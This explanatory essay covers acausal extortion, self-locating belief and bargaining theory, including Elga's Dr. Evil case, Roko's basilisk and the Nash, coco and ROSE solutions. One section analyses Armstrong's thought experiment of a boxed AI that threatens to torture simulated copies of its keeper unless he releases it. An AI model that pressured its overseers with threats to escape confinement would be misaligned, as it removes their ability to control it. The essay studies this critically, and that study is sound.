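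Incentives may do more to separate benefactors from threateners, because a target that refuses threats but accepts fair trades attracts benefactors and discourages most threateners. *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong guide for anxious readers, quotes an argument by the researcher Andrew Critch that also favours benefactors. The guide presents distant civilisations as a kind of society with shared norms, whose members could refuse deals they found objectionable. If so, a lone threatener's wishes would be poor evidence of what such agents want as a group. The guide adds that the topic is far from settled.

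Measuring the weights is harder than naming considerations on each side. The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A change of language that lengthens one description by 20 bits cuts its weight by a factor of about a million, so one language could favour the statue-lover and another the statue-hater. Observation cannot show which language is right, because both agents live in worlds that the target has already ruled out. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggests that an agent might revise its prior by reflecting on the principles for setting one, but philosophers do not agree on those principles.

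Someone with no idea which of two opposed demands has more weight could reasonably treat them as equal and obey neither. This reasoning is less secure if the possible harm is unlimited, because even the slightest suspicion that one demand has more weight could then matter. If the harm is limited to the equivalent of $1 billion, spending $1 to obey the statue-lover is justified only if the statue-lover outweighs the statue-hater by more than one billionth of the whole prior. Nobody has a method for estimating the weights of possible agents that precisely.

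## Threats that exploit doubt about being in a simulation

A threatener can also pressure a target by making it unsure which of several individuals it is. The threatener creates, or claims to have created, copies of the target and plans to harm any copy that refuses a demand. The target may not care about copies, but it cannot tell whether it is one. Philosophers call beliefs about who one is or what time it is *self-locating beliefs*.

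### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who plans to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force cannot reach him, so it tells him in a message that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences always match Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

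Elga argues that Dr. Evil should now have the same credence, or degree of belief, in being Dup as in being Dr. Evil, and should therefore surrender to avoid the risk of torture. The equal credence follows from a principle Elga calls Indifference: if two individuals in the same possible world are in states that feel exactly alike, someone in that state should think they are equally likely to be either one. The principle does not apply across possible worlds, so it does not require anyone to give even odds to being a lone brain in a vat.

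Elga defends the principle with another case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Al and his duplicate wake up in states that feel the same. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads when he wakes:

- It should be 10%.
- It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
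- It should stay at 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

If *a* is his credence that he is Al, the first two claims give a probability of 0.1*a* to "heads and Al" and 0.9(1 − *a*) to "tails and duplicate". The third then requires

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1$$

which holds only if *a* is one half. If Al were 90% sure that he was Al, the left side would be 50%.

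To support the third claim, Elga changes the experiment so that only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate wakes up after tails. Al fell asleep with a credence of 10% in heads. Elga thinks waking gives no evidence about the coin, because someone was going to wake up feeling like this either way. If Al trusted his memories of being Al, he would conclude that the coin had landed heads. But the duplicate would wrongly draw the same conclusion after tails, and tails is nine times as likely as heads.

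Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that the principle confuses uncertainty with risk. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1 in 37, but someone who can't tell whether he is a duplicate merely has no reason to favour either answer. Weatherson would represent that person's belief by a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80% for each answer, which treats the two alike without setting either at one half.

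Weatherson illustrates the mistake in Elga's argument with a bet. Mack rolls a die to decide which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, but knows nothing about the horses. At first she assigns a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed on 2. Then she learns that Mack's horse has won, so the die landed on 2 exactly if horse 2 won. She has no definite probability for horse 2 having won, so she no longer has one for the die having landed on 2. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads exactly if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his 10% credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at 10%.

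He also shows that the principle causes trouble if there are infinitely many duplicates, because each possible identity then gets a probability of zero, although the probabilities should add up to one. He finds this argument persuasive but not conclusive.

Even if Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil may have to surrender. If his credence in being Dup ranges from 20% to 80%, and a 20% risk of torture is enough to make him give in, the lack of an exact figure makes no difference. Imprecision helps him only if the range extends close to zero. Weatherson allows ranges as wide as 0% to 100%, but a range that wide leaves it unclear what Dr. Evil should do.

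### The boxed AI and its copies

Armstrong posed a related problem in 2010. An advanced AI system is confined to a computer and can communicate with its keeper, Dave, only by text. It tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and place them in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. Each copy that decides not to release it will suffer a thousand subjective years of torture. The AI then asks Dave how certain he is that he is outside the computer. In one variant, Dave knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

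Dave cannot rule out being a copy by replying that the AI has not made any yet, because a copy would read the same message and could give the same reply.

Suppose there are *N* copies and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of the *N* + 1 individuals. A copy that refuses suffers a punishment worth *T*, and the original suffers a loss of *L* if he complies. The expected values are

$$EU(\text{comply}) = -\frac{L}{N+1} \qquad EU(\text{refuse}) = -\frac{NT}{N+1}$$

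so complying looks better if *N* × *T* is greater than *L*. With 1,000 copies, a punishment as bad as losing $10,000 and a loss of $1,000,000 from releasing the AI, complying costs Dave $999 on average and refusing costs him $9,990. With fewer than 100 copies, refusing would be better.

### When all the copies choose alike

This calculation treats Dave's choice as affecting only himself, whether he is the original or a copy, as CDT does. But exact copies who read the same message will make the same decision. Only the original can release the AI, yet a copy that complies can be sure that the original complies too.

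Whether this link matters depends on what the loss is. If *L* is money from the original's bank account, a selfish copy has no reason to mind losing it, and the figures stay the same. But *L* could instead be damage to the outside world, which Dave cares about even if he is a copy. Under EDT or FDT, complying would then cost him the full $1,000,000 whether or not he is a copy, while refusing would still cost him $9,990, so he should refuse. Creating more copies would barely change this, because his expected punishment can never exceed $10,000.

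Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues more generally that the right decision depends on how copies value one another. Someone devoted to a single cause in the outside world should refuse the boxed AI, because only complying damages the cause. Someone who adds up everyone's losses should compare $1,000,000 with the copies' total of $10,000,000, and comply if the AI will punish refusers in any case.

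A policy chosen in advance also depends on these attitudes. Before the AI makes any copies, Dave knows that he is the original. If he cares only about what happens to the original, a policy of refusing has no downside for him, however many copies the AI creates. Armstrong assumes that agents can commit their future selves to a decision, unless those selves forget the commitment or have different preferences. Dave's copies would remember it, but a selfish copy would have different preferences, because it would want to avoid its own punishment, which Dave had no reason to consider when he committed. Under UDT the copy would still refuse, because it would judge the policy by the preferences Dave had when he chose it.

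### When Dave doubts that the copies exist

The theory of self-location matters a great deal if Dave is unsure whether there are 1,000 copies, but makes no difference if he is certain that there are. The two main theories give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty wakes once if a fair coin lands heads, and twice, with no memory of the first awakening, if it lands tails.

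Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), she keeps the ordinary probability of each possible world and treats herself as a random observer within it, so her credence in heads on waking is 1/2. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), she reasons as if she were chosen at random from all possible observers. Worlds with more observers therefore count for more, and her credence in heads is 1/3.

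Let *c* be the ordinary probability that the AI has created its *N* copies. Dave's probability of being one of them is

$$P_{\text{SSA}} = \frac{cN}{N+1} \qquad P_{\text{SIA}} = \frac{cN}{1+cN}$$

If *c* is 20%, his chance of being a copy is about 20% under SSA and 99.5% under SIA. A selfish Dave who follows CDT should therefore refuse under SSA, where the average cost is $800,200 for complying and $1,998 for refusing, but comply under SIA, where the average cost is $4,975 for complying and $9,950 for refusing.

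The table gives the value of *c* above which Dave should comply, for the same *N*, *T* and *L* and assuming the AI will punish refusers whatever Dave's policy is.

| How Dave decides | Whose losses he counts | Comply if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | His own | 99.1% |
| CDT with SIA | His own | 10% |
| EDT with SSA | Everyone's, added up | 10% |
| EDT with SIA | Everyone's, added up | 0.011% |
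| Policy chosen in advance | Everyone's, added up | 10% |
| Policy chosen in advance | The original's | Never |

The second and third rows fit Armstrong's observation that EDT with SSA usually leads to the same decisions as CDT with SIA. He concludes that we cannot infer an agent's probabilities or decision theory from its actions alone. EDT with SIA gives a far lower threshold because it counts the copies twice, once as evidence that they exist and again as individuals the decision affects.

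Game theorists face the same choice between approaches when players forget what they did earlier. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies such games, including Sleeping Beauty. It treats EDT combined with a version of the 1/2 answer as one alternative to following the plan that is best in advance.

### What the copies cost, and the evidence for them

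The copies cannot release the AI, so creating them helps it only by making Dave more likely to comply. If the AI values the resources needed to run each copy at *k* and values release at *G*, creating *N* copies is worthwhile only if this raises the chance of release by more than *kN*/*G*. It could save those resources by lying about the copies, since Dave responds to what he believes. It could also create fewer copies and threaten each with something worse, because the first calculation depends only on *N* × *T*.

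The AI also has a problem with timing. If it runs the copies before writing to Dave, it learns from them how he will respond, and it gains nothing by threatening him if they refuse. If it runs them afterwards, he may switch it off before it can do much. To fit a thousand years of experience into the ten seconds he might need to reach the switch, it would have to run each copy about three billion times faster than real time. Even an AI that could do this would still need a motive to punish the copies after Dave had refused.

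Elga and Armstrong both stipulate that the threatener is honest, which gives the target unusually good evidence. An ordinary boxed AI would have an obvious motive to lie. It would also have trouble making an exact copy of someone it knew only from text messages, because it would lack most of that person's memories.

The AI might instead invent people with false memories, but Elga's principle would not require Dave to give even odds to being one of them. The principle applies when someone is confident that others in his world share his exact state. The idea that an AI invented Dave's whole past is closer to ordinary scepticism, which Elga thinks it reasonable to give very little credence. If the AI predicted every sentence Dave was about to type, that would be better evidence that the copies exist, but it would also suggest that the AI could predict a refusal.

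If Dave has only the AI's word to go on, the AI can still claim a larger number of copies. Suppose he gives its claim a 1% probability. Under SIA, a selfish Dave who follows CDT should comply once the AI claims more than 10,000 copies, unless the larger number makes the claim less believable. Pascal's mugging raises the same difficulty. Under SSA, his chance of being a copy stays below 1% however many copies the AI claims, so complying makes sense only if the punishment is more than 99 times as bad as the loss.

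### Copies made by the target

A target could defend itself with copies of its own. Elga points out that Dr. Evil could have filled his base in advance with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and set to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should not surrender.

Elga argues that a memory of making the brains is good evidence that Dr. Evil made them, but not that the person remembering is Dr. Evil. This is his reply to the objection that someone who trusts the memory should also believe that he made the brains.

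In this example, Dave would need more than 900 copies that each lose $10,000 for complying. With exactly 900, the copies would lose $9,000,000 and the original $1,000,000, which together match the $10,000,000 that the AI's copies lose by refusing. But the AI could then make thousands more copies, and Dave could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable with a conclusion that lets the fate of the Earth depend on such a "brain race".

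Even without this defence, the possibility of being a simulation can give a target a reason to refuse. Suppose the predictor in mechanical blackmail makes her forecast by running one simulation of the target, and the simulation cares about the original's money. If a target that follows CDT is the simulation, refusing prevents the letter and saves the original $1,000. If it is the original, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying. It should therefore refuse only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the simulation, so it still pays if it considers the two possibilities equally likely.

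### Concern for the copies themselves

Dave might comply because he fears that he is a copy, or because he wants to protect the copies even if he is certain that he is not one. These reasons are different but easy to confuse, because both can lead to the condition that *N* × *T* is greater than *L*.

If the AI threatens simulated strangers who are nothing like Dave, he has no reason to fear for himself, but he may still care about the strangers, much as a government cares about hostages. Both fear for himself and concern for others depend on whether simulations can have experiences. If they can't, the AI has nobody to hurt, and anyone who feels anything can be sure of not being a simulation.

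Concern for the copies can favour refusing. If the AI would create them only because it expects Dave to give in for their sake, being known to refuse protects them. Someone who counts everyone's losses does better to refuse if *r*/*p* is below *L*/(*NT*), which is 10% in the example, where *r* and *p* again stand for the threats that refusers and payers receive. Copies that already exist matter morally whatever the AI's reason for making them, so someone who refuses still has reason to stop their suffering as quickly as possible. If the AI were mistreating them for purposes of its own, as the neighbour might play music because he loves it, paying it to stop could be a fair trade.

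## The case that acausal extortion is a negligible risk

In Roko's basilisk, the best-known example of acausal extortion, the threatener does not exist yet and, unlike the boxed AI that can speak to Dave, sends no message. LessWrong users broadly agree that such a threat cannot work on humans, but they give different reasons.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI system might punish people who had known it could exist and had not done enough to help. The name refers to a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument was supposed to put the reader in danger. The argument runs roughly as follows:

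1. People may one day build an extremely powerful AI system that pursues humanity's considered goals.
2. Such a system would want people to have created it as early as possible.
3. It would follow a decision theory like UDT, so it could treat the choices of people who had modelled it as linked to its own.
4. People who think carefully about the system can work out whether it would punish those who did not help.
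5. Some of them would help more if they concluded that it would.
6. The system therefore gains from a policy of punishing people who understood all this and still did less than they could.

Roko had in mind donors who gave less than all their disposable income to reducing existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival. He concluded that nobody should build such a system.

Roko mentioned that the idea had given one person terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. According to LessWrong, most users had rejected the argument, but the ban attracted attention and led outsiders to assume that users believed it. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called the idea "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Yudkowsky said that year that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that someone might find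 a version that worked and saw no benefit to readers in learning about it.

Yudkowsky also thought it obvious that a system with humanity's goals would not torture people, since torture is contrary to those goals. Later versions of the argument therefore drop the assumption that the system is benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post from April 2026 that readers voted down, describes a system whose only goal is to exist in as many possible worlds as it can. Its author is worried by the argument and gives an unusually full set of replies to the sceptics.

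### What punishment would gain the threatener

A system that followed CDT would not punish anyone for what they had already done, like the later of the two programs that run at different times. The usual reply is that a policy of punishing might be worthwhile under UDT, because it might make people more likely to help.

Tailcalled, a LessWrong user whom the 2026 post quotes, answers that this depends on how the system starts out. A system that begins with CDT may have reasons to start making acausal deals, but only ones that begin after the change. It would see no reason to punish people for what they did before it existed. The post counters that theories like UDT do better in cases such as Newcomb's problem, so a system might adopt one in full. Nobody knows which decision theory a future system would follow.

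Even under UDT, the policy has to be worth its cost. Suppose the system gains *G* from each person who helps and spends *k* on punishing each person who doesn't. Let *s* be the chance that a person helps if the system really would punish refusers, and *b* the chance that they help if it is bluffing. Compared with bluffing, a policy of punishing is then worth

$$(s-b)\,G-(1-s)\,k$$

per person. For two programs that can read each other's code, *s* could be 100% and *b* zero, so the policy is worth *G*. But someone whose fear comes from reading about the basilisk will feel the same fear whatever the system later does. For that person *s* equals *b*, and punishment costs the system something and gains it nothing. This is why Yudkowsky thinks that any such system would much rather bluff. If *G* is $1,000, *k* is $500 and 10% of people would help a bluffer, sincerity pays only if it raises that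 share above 40%.

A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the 2023 guide by the LessWrong moderator Raemon, asked why a slight increase in the chance of help would not be enough. It could be if punishment cost very little. With *k* at one cent, sincerity would be worthwhile if it raised the share of helpers by about one person in 110,000. So the cost of punishment settles the matter only if *s* and *b* are equal or extremely close, which depends on how well people can tell what the system would really do.

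### How well people can model a superintelligence

Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target for such a threat even if they tried. Raemon thinks that simulating an AI system closely enough to make a specific, conditional deal with it might take a brain the size of a planet, and that vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough. A commenter on Raemon's guide adds that even a deep understanding of a decision theory is different from implementing it, so a person can understand how two UDT agents would respond to each other without being one.

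The 2026 post objects that a person needs to understand only the part of the system that decides whether to punish, and that the argument for punishing is short. But the post also describes how the system could work through this argument in a walled-off part of its mind and then ignore the result. The post replies that if the system has good reason to ignore the argument, the person was wrong to think the argument was sound.

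This answer concedes most of what the sceptics need. A person can't judge whether the argument is sound without knowing what other considerations the system would weigh against it, and the post lists several that it cannot resolve.

A weaker form of the objection is harder to dismiss. Careful human thinkers might be slightly more likely to conclude that punishing people is the best policy if it really is, which would make *s* slightly larger than *b*. No sceptic has proved that the difference is zero. Yudkowsky claims to know of further obstacles, but he has chosen not to publish them, so others have little reason to rely on his claim.

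The argument from human inability also applies only to humans. Another commenter on Raemon's guide agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AI systems probably doesn't work, but was "pretty worried about what happens after AI is developed". Advanced systems might model one another well enough for the threats to be real, whether or not they share human values.

### Targets that do not respond, and rival threateners

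Whether such threats benefit the extorter depends partly on the target. In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky described an "obvious equilibrium" in which agents make beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal extortion. A person can ignore the threat without making any special commitment. The system would gain only from what people do, so it gains nothing from someone who is frightened but carries on as before.

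The 2026 post replies that many people remain disturbed after hearing the counterarguments, and that some of them will probably act on their fear. The system might then expect threats to work on people in general, and so punish even those who refused. But people who act on an imagined threat would help even if the system never punished anyone. They raise *b* as much as *s*, so they give the system no reason to carry out the threat.

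Another LessWrong user, Interstice, suggested that many AI systems could emerge and that each would have a reason to punish people who helped its rivals. Even the published versions of the basilisk demand different things. Roko's wanted people to give money to reduce existential risk, while the one in the 2026 post wants people to speed up its creation, whatever the danger to them.

Opposed threats, such as those from the statue-lover and the statue-hater, need not cancel exactly. The post argues that they are especially unlikely to cancel here, because an AI system that people might build within decades is far more plausible than a mugger with magic powers. It also argues that systems able to compete acausally would probably be able to cooperate instead. But if they can, they might agree to leave people alone as easily as to extort them.

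### Acausal normalcy

In *Acausal normalcy*, which Raemon's guide quotes at length, Andrew Critch describes distant civilisations as a kind of society. He expects them to influence one another mainly through shared norms, because bargaining with one partner at a time is inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what many others value, so that they all have a reason to reward it. It could also help decide which conduct the group tolerates. Critch compares this to moral philosophy, and expects respect for others' boundaries to be among the most widely shared norms.

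He also thinks the civilisations would not need to simulate one another, because arguments about one another avoid the endless regress of two programs that each run the other. Let *x* stand for "both civilisations keep the norm" and □*x* for "there is a proof of *x*". Suppose that both will keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true:

$$\Box(\Box x \rightarrow x) \rightarrow x$$

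If *x* were provable, the weaker statement □*x* → *x* would be provable too, so both would keep the norm. This reasoning itself proves □*x* → *x*, so the condition is met and both keep the norm. Logicians call this result Payor's lemma.

If Critch is right, a threatener would have to consider what many other agents think of extortion, as well as whether its target would give in. Yudkowsky has similarly argued that sane agents should oppose anyone who threatens others with whatever they most want to avoid, because nobody wants to live in a world where that is a normal way to negotiate.

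This reasoning is in tension with the argument from human inability. If short arguments can replace simulations, perhaps people can reason about distant minds well enough to be threatened. An anxious commenter on Raemon's guide said that this made Critch's picture "a bit more scary", and the 2026 post makes the same objection. The two arguments are compatible if short proofs can establish what a broad class of agents would accept but not what one particular agent would do to one particular person, though nobody has shown that short proofs have this limit.

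The post's other objection is that the norms might not protect humans. People leave animals out of their own moral bargaining, partly because animals cannot argue back, and superintelligent systems might treat people the same way. However, beings that cannot take part in acausal reasoning are also poor targets for acausal threats. There is no point, for example, in trying to influence a cow with a secret policy that it would have to deduce. The objection therefore holds only if people are too simple for the norms to cover but can still reason well enough to be extorted.

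Critch does not expect AI systems to discover and obey these norms automatically. Raemon adds that some people expect superintelligent systems to rely on neither proofs nor simulations.

### Three conclusions that need separate support

The sceptics have good arguments that people alive today have nothing to fear from acausal extortion. LessWrong users agree on this but not on the reason, which the 2026 post describes as a weakness. But sceptics can reasonably give different reasons, because a threat made without contact fails if any one of its conditions is not met.

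The arguments do not quantify the risk. The post claims that even a 0.1% chance of severe punishment would justify giving in. This is the reasoning of Pascal's mugging, and it would also require obeying any rival system that is about as likely to exist and makes the opposite demand.

The claim that advanced agents will never face acausal threats has much weaker support. Such agents might be able to read one another's code and might follow UDT from the start, which would remove the obstacles that protect humans. Their remaining protections would be a policy of refusal and the hope of shared norms. According to LessWrong, nobody has shown that theories like UDT lead agents to give in to extortion, but an extortion-free equilibrium has not been formally defined.

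The topic may still need research. The commenter who worried about the period after advanced AI thinks that understanding the issue requires solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help. They therefore want AI systems whose philosophical ability keeps pace with their other abilities, so that the systems can correct their users' mistakes. Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that many questions would matter a great deal if anyone could make progress on them, but are unimportant in practice because nobody knows how. This is a reason to give acausal extortion a low priority until someone has a promising approach, but it doesn't show that the topic can safely be ignored for good.

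### What moderators tell people who are worried

Raemon wrote his guide because, about once a month, a new user came to LessWrong worried about Roko's basilisk or something like it. Other users would explain why they needn't worry, and the newcomer would ask about a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In his experience, no amount of explanation satisfied them. He thinks many are caught in a loop in which going over the idea makes them more anxious, so he advises against trying to understand the subject thoroughly enough to feel safe.

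He suggests finding another interesting topic to think about, and looking after sleep, exercise, food and time with friends. If someone wants to talk it through, he recommends asking a friend for one or two conversations with a clear limit, preferably in person. If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, he suggests seeing a psychiatrist about possible anxiety or depression, which he guesses is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. He also expects a therapist to help, and a commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade.

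Raemon describes all this as his first guesses, and says he has not seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. But he knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, and they get on with their daily lives without worrying about extortion.

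## Accepting unfair demands only some of the time

An agent that refuses every threat has to recognise threats, but even a demand for $80 for a bicycle can be trade or extortion, depending on the baseline. Yudkowsky has proposed a rule that treats all demands alike. The agent works out what the other side would get from a fair outcome, then accepts demands for more than that only some of the time, so that making them brings the other side slightly less on average than the fair outcome would.

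### Dividing $100

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 in total if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the other cooperates in all four. That would give it 14 and its partner 9.

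The partner would gain by agreeing, since 9 is more than 8, but a program known to agree will get only offers like this one. Yudkowsky therefore thinks the partner should refuse. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other program, because 11 is less than the 12 the other program would have got from a fair deal. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one.

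Yudkowsky later used chance to achieve this, in a novel. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a LessWrong post, restates his rule for the ultimatum game, in which a proposer says how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the sum is $100 and the responder considers $50 each to be fair. If the proposer demands *x* dollars and the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer gets *px* on average. Demanding more than $50 doesn't pay if

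$$p\,x < 50, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{50}{x}$$

For a demand of $60, the limit is 5/6, or about 83.3%. If the responder accepts 83% of the time, the proposer averages $49.80 and would have done better to ask for $50. The responder averages $33.20. Larger demands have lower limits:

| Proposer demands | Limit on the chance of acceptance | Proposer's average at the limit | Responder's average at the limit |
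|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 83.3% | $50 | $33.33 |
| $70 | 71.4% | $50 | $21.43 |
| $80 | 62.5% | $50 | $12.50 |
| $90 | 55.6% | $50 | $5.56 |

The responder should accept an unfair demand with a probability slightly below the limit, which is the point where the proposer expects to gain as much as from a fair demand. The probability should be further below the limit for larger demands, so that the proposer loses more by asking for more.

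A simpler policy is to reject every demand above $50. It works equally well against proposers who adjust to the responder, since they do best by asking for $50 under either policy. The policies differ when some proposers don't adjust. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposers believe they deserve $60 and always ask for it, while the other 80 ask for whatever pays them best but leave the responder at least $1.

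| Responder's policy | Gets from each sincere proposer | Gets from each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | $40 | $1 | $8.80 |
| Accept demands up to $60 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Reject demands above $50 | $0 | $50 | $40 |
| Accept $60 just under 5/6 of the time | about $33 | $50 | about $46.70 |

A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that the rule gives proposers no more reason to be fair than a fixed limit does, and that it encourages optimists to ask for too much, hoping the responder will accept. If many proposers do this, the responder may do better with the fixed limit.

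### When both sides are sincere

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing $100, and they honestly disagree about what is fair: she thinks it is 60–40 in her favour, and he thinks it is 50–50. She asks for $60, and he accepts just under 5/6 of the time. She averages about $50, which is $10 less than she thinks she deserves. He averages about $33, which is $17 less than he thinks he deserves. On average, about $17 goes to neither of them.

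If he always accepted, he would lose only $10 by his own standard and she would lose nothing, but other proposers would then have a reason to adopt her idea of fairness. If he always rejected her demand, she would lose $60 and he would lose $50. The rule therefore loses much less money than outright refusal when the disagreement is small. If she had sincerely believed an 80–20 split was fair, though, the rule would lose over a third of the money on average.

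Armstrong suggested a less wasteful arrangement in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, in which each side gets the share that the other considers fair for it. Here she would get $50, he would get $40, and they would throw away $10. But she would get $50 whatever share she assigned to him, so she would lose nothing by saying that he deserved $0. Another commenter worried about "pirates", agents who hurt the other side as much as they can when doing so doesn't change their own payoff.

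Yudkowsky's 2013 version avoids this by reducing both sides' payoffs with every step away from fairness. Each agent lists outcomes it would accept, starting with the one it considers fair, such as 100 each, then 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The two agents look for an outcome that both accept. A commenter worked out that as the reductions shrink towards zero, the result approaches Armstrong's.

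### The same rule for threats

In the ultimatum game, a rejection costs the proposer only the money she would have received. A threatener may also have to pay for execution. Let *F* be what the other side would gain from a fair outcome, *D* what it gains if the target gives in, and *k* what it loses if the target refuses. The demand doesn't pay if

$$pD-(1-p)k < F, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p < \frac{F+k}{D+k}$$

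With *F* at $50, *D* at $60 and *k* at zero, the limit is again 5/6.

The program that demands $1,000 would spend $500 to do $10,000 of damage if refused. If it deserves nothing, *F* is zero and the limit is one third, the same share of targets that had to pay for it to profit from punishing every refuser. If the program has already bound itself to punish every refuser, a target that pays a third of the time loses $7,000 on average, instead of the $10,000 it would lose by always refusing.

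The saving is much larger in mechanical blackmail, where publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000 and she demands only $1,000. She breaks even if the target pays about 99.9% of the time. A target who pays slightly less often makes the letter unprofitable, yet loses only about $2,000 on average when a letter is sent by mistake. With a 1% error rate, this policy loses about $20 on average, compared with $990 for always paying and $10,000 for always refusing.

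However, the blackmailer would have to distinguish a target who pays 99.9% of the time from one who always pays. If she can't, she will write to both, and the first will lose about twice as much per letter as the second. A target who pays half the time is easier to identify, but loses about $5,000 on average at the same error rate.

The rule also makes commitment races less destructive. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, two drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves get −0.5 each on average. If one driver commits to going straight, the other can swerve just under 95% of the time. The committed driver then averages slightly less than −0.5, so agreeing to the coin toss would have been better. The other driver averages about −1.45, compared with −10 if they never swerved.

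Under this rule, the agent doesn't need to distinguish threats from hard bargaining, but it must still recognise natural hazards, such as a real boulder in the road. It also needs a value for *F*.

### What is fair when the parties can hurt each other

Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and leaves open what it should be. Game theorists usually start from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if negotiations fail. The Nash solution maximises the product of the sides' gains over this point. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to cases where the players choose the disagreement point themselves. In this *variable-threat bargaining*, each player names what it would do if talks failed, knowing that the players will then apply the bargaining solution. The threats influence the deal even though the players don't carry them out.

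Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give the example of two hot-dog vendors. Call them Vera, who earns $3 per customer, and Will, who earns $1. The beach has 200 customers a day and the airport has 80. If both vendors choose the same place, they share its customers equally. Their daily earnings, with Vera's first, are:

| | Will at the airport | Will at the beach |
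|---|---|---|
| Vera at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Vera at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

Vera and Will each earn more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement they both go there. Together they would earn the most, $680, if Vera took the beach and Will took the airport.

If they can't pay each other, each threatens to go to the beach, which makes $300 for Vera and $100 for Will the disagreement point. Nash's solution is then to toss a coin each day to decide who goes to the beach, which gives Vera an average of $420 and Will $140.

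If they can pay each other, Kalai and Kalai recommend the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". They split the game into two parts:

- In the cooperative part, both vendors receive the average of their earnings. The best average is $340.
- In the competitive part, Vera receives half the difference between her earnings and Will's, and Will loses the same amount. She tries to make the difference large and he tries to make it small. Both go to the beach, where half the difference is $100.

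Adding the parts gives Vera $440 and Will $240. In practice, she takes the beach, earns $600 and pays him $160 to work at the airport. Kalai and Kalai point out that the main bargaining solutions, including Nash's variable-threat version, all give this result when side payments are possible. They also show that this is the only solution satisfying five simple axioms, one of which is that a player never loses by gaining an extra option.

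Suppose Will acquires a device that can destroy $200 of Vera's earnings at no cost to him. Half the difference at the beach falls from $100 to zero, so the coco value becomes $340 each. Vera now pays him $100 more than before in exchange for his not using the device.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the LessWrong user Diffractor objects that this rewards people for inventing ways to hurt one another, and proposes giving up the axiom about extra options. For example, if a car in a game of Chicken never had a steering wheel, any sensible opponent would swerve. Adding a steering wheel would weaken the driver's position, because the opponent could then demand that the driver swerve sometimes.

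Diffractor suggests, among other things, using a disagreement point at which each side does what is best for itself, given what the other does. If using the device cost Will even a cent, he wouldn't use it at such a point, and his payment would return to $160. But many games have several such points. A commenter added that players would have a reason to change their own preferences before bargaining, much as the noisy neighbour trained himself to love loud music.

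In 2022 Diffractor proposed another solution, the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It averages the results of two imaginary negotiations, one with each player moving first. The first mover chooses an action and pays the other player just enough to respond in the way that is best for both of them together. The other player may then suggest a plan that is better overall, and keeps any extra gain as long as the first mover loses nothing.

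- If Vera moves first, she takes the beach. Will could earn $100 there and would earn $80 at the airport, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport. She ends up with $580 and he ends up with $100.
- If Will moves first, he takes the beach. Vera could earn $300 there and would earn $240 at the airport, so he would have to pay her $60 to go to the airport, leaving him $140. She suggests that she take the beach instead and guarantee him his $140. She ends up with $540.

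The averages are $560 for Vera and $120 for Will. The device doesn't change them, because using it would lower Vera's earnings equally at the beach and the airport. Will would still have to pay her $60 to move.

| Solution | Without the device (Vera, Will) | With the device (Vera, Will) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, no side payments | $420, $140 | $320, $173 |
| Coco | $440, $240 | $340, $340 |
| ROSE | $560, $120 | $560, $120 |

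The ROSE value can look unfair in other ways. If a baker has already baked a loaf and would otherwise throw it away, he gets about a cent for it, because a cent is enough to make him hand it over.

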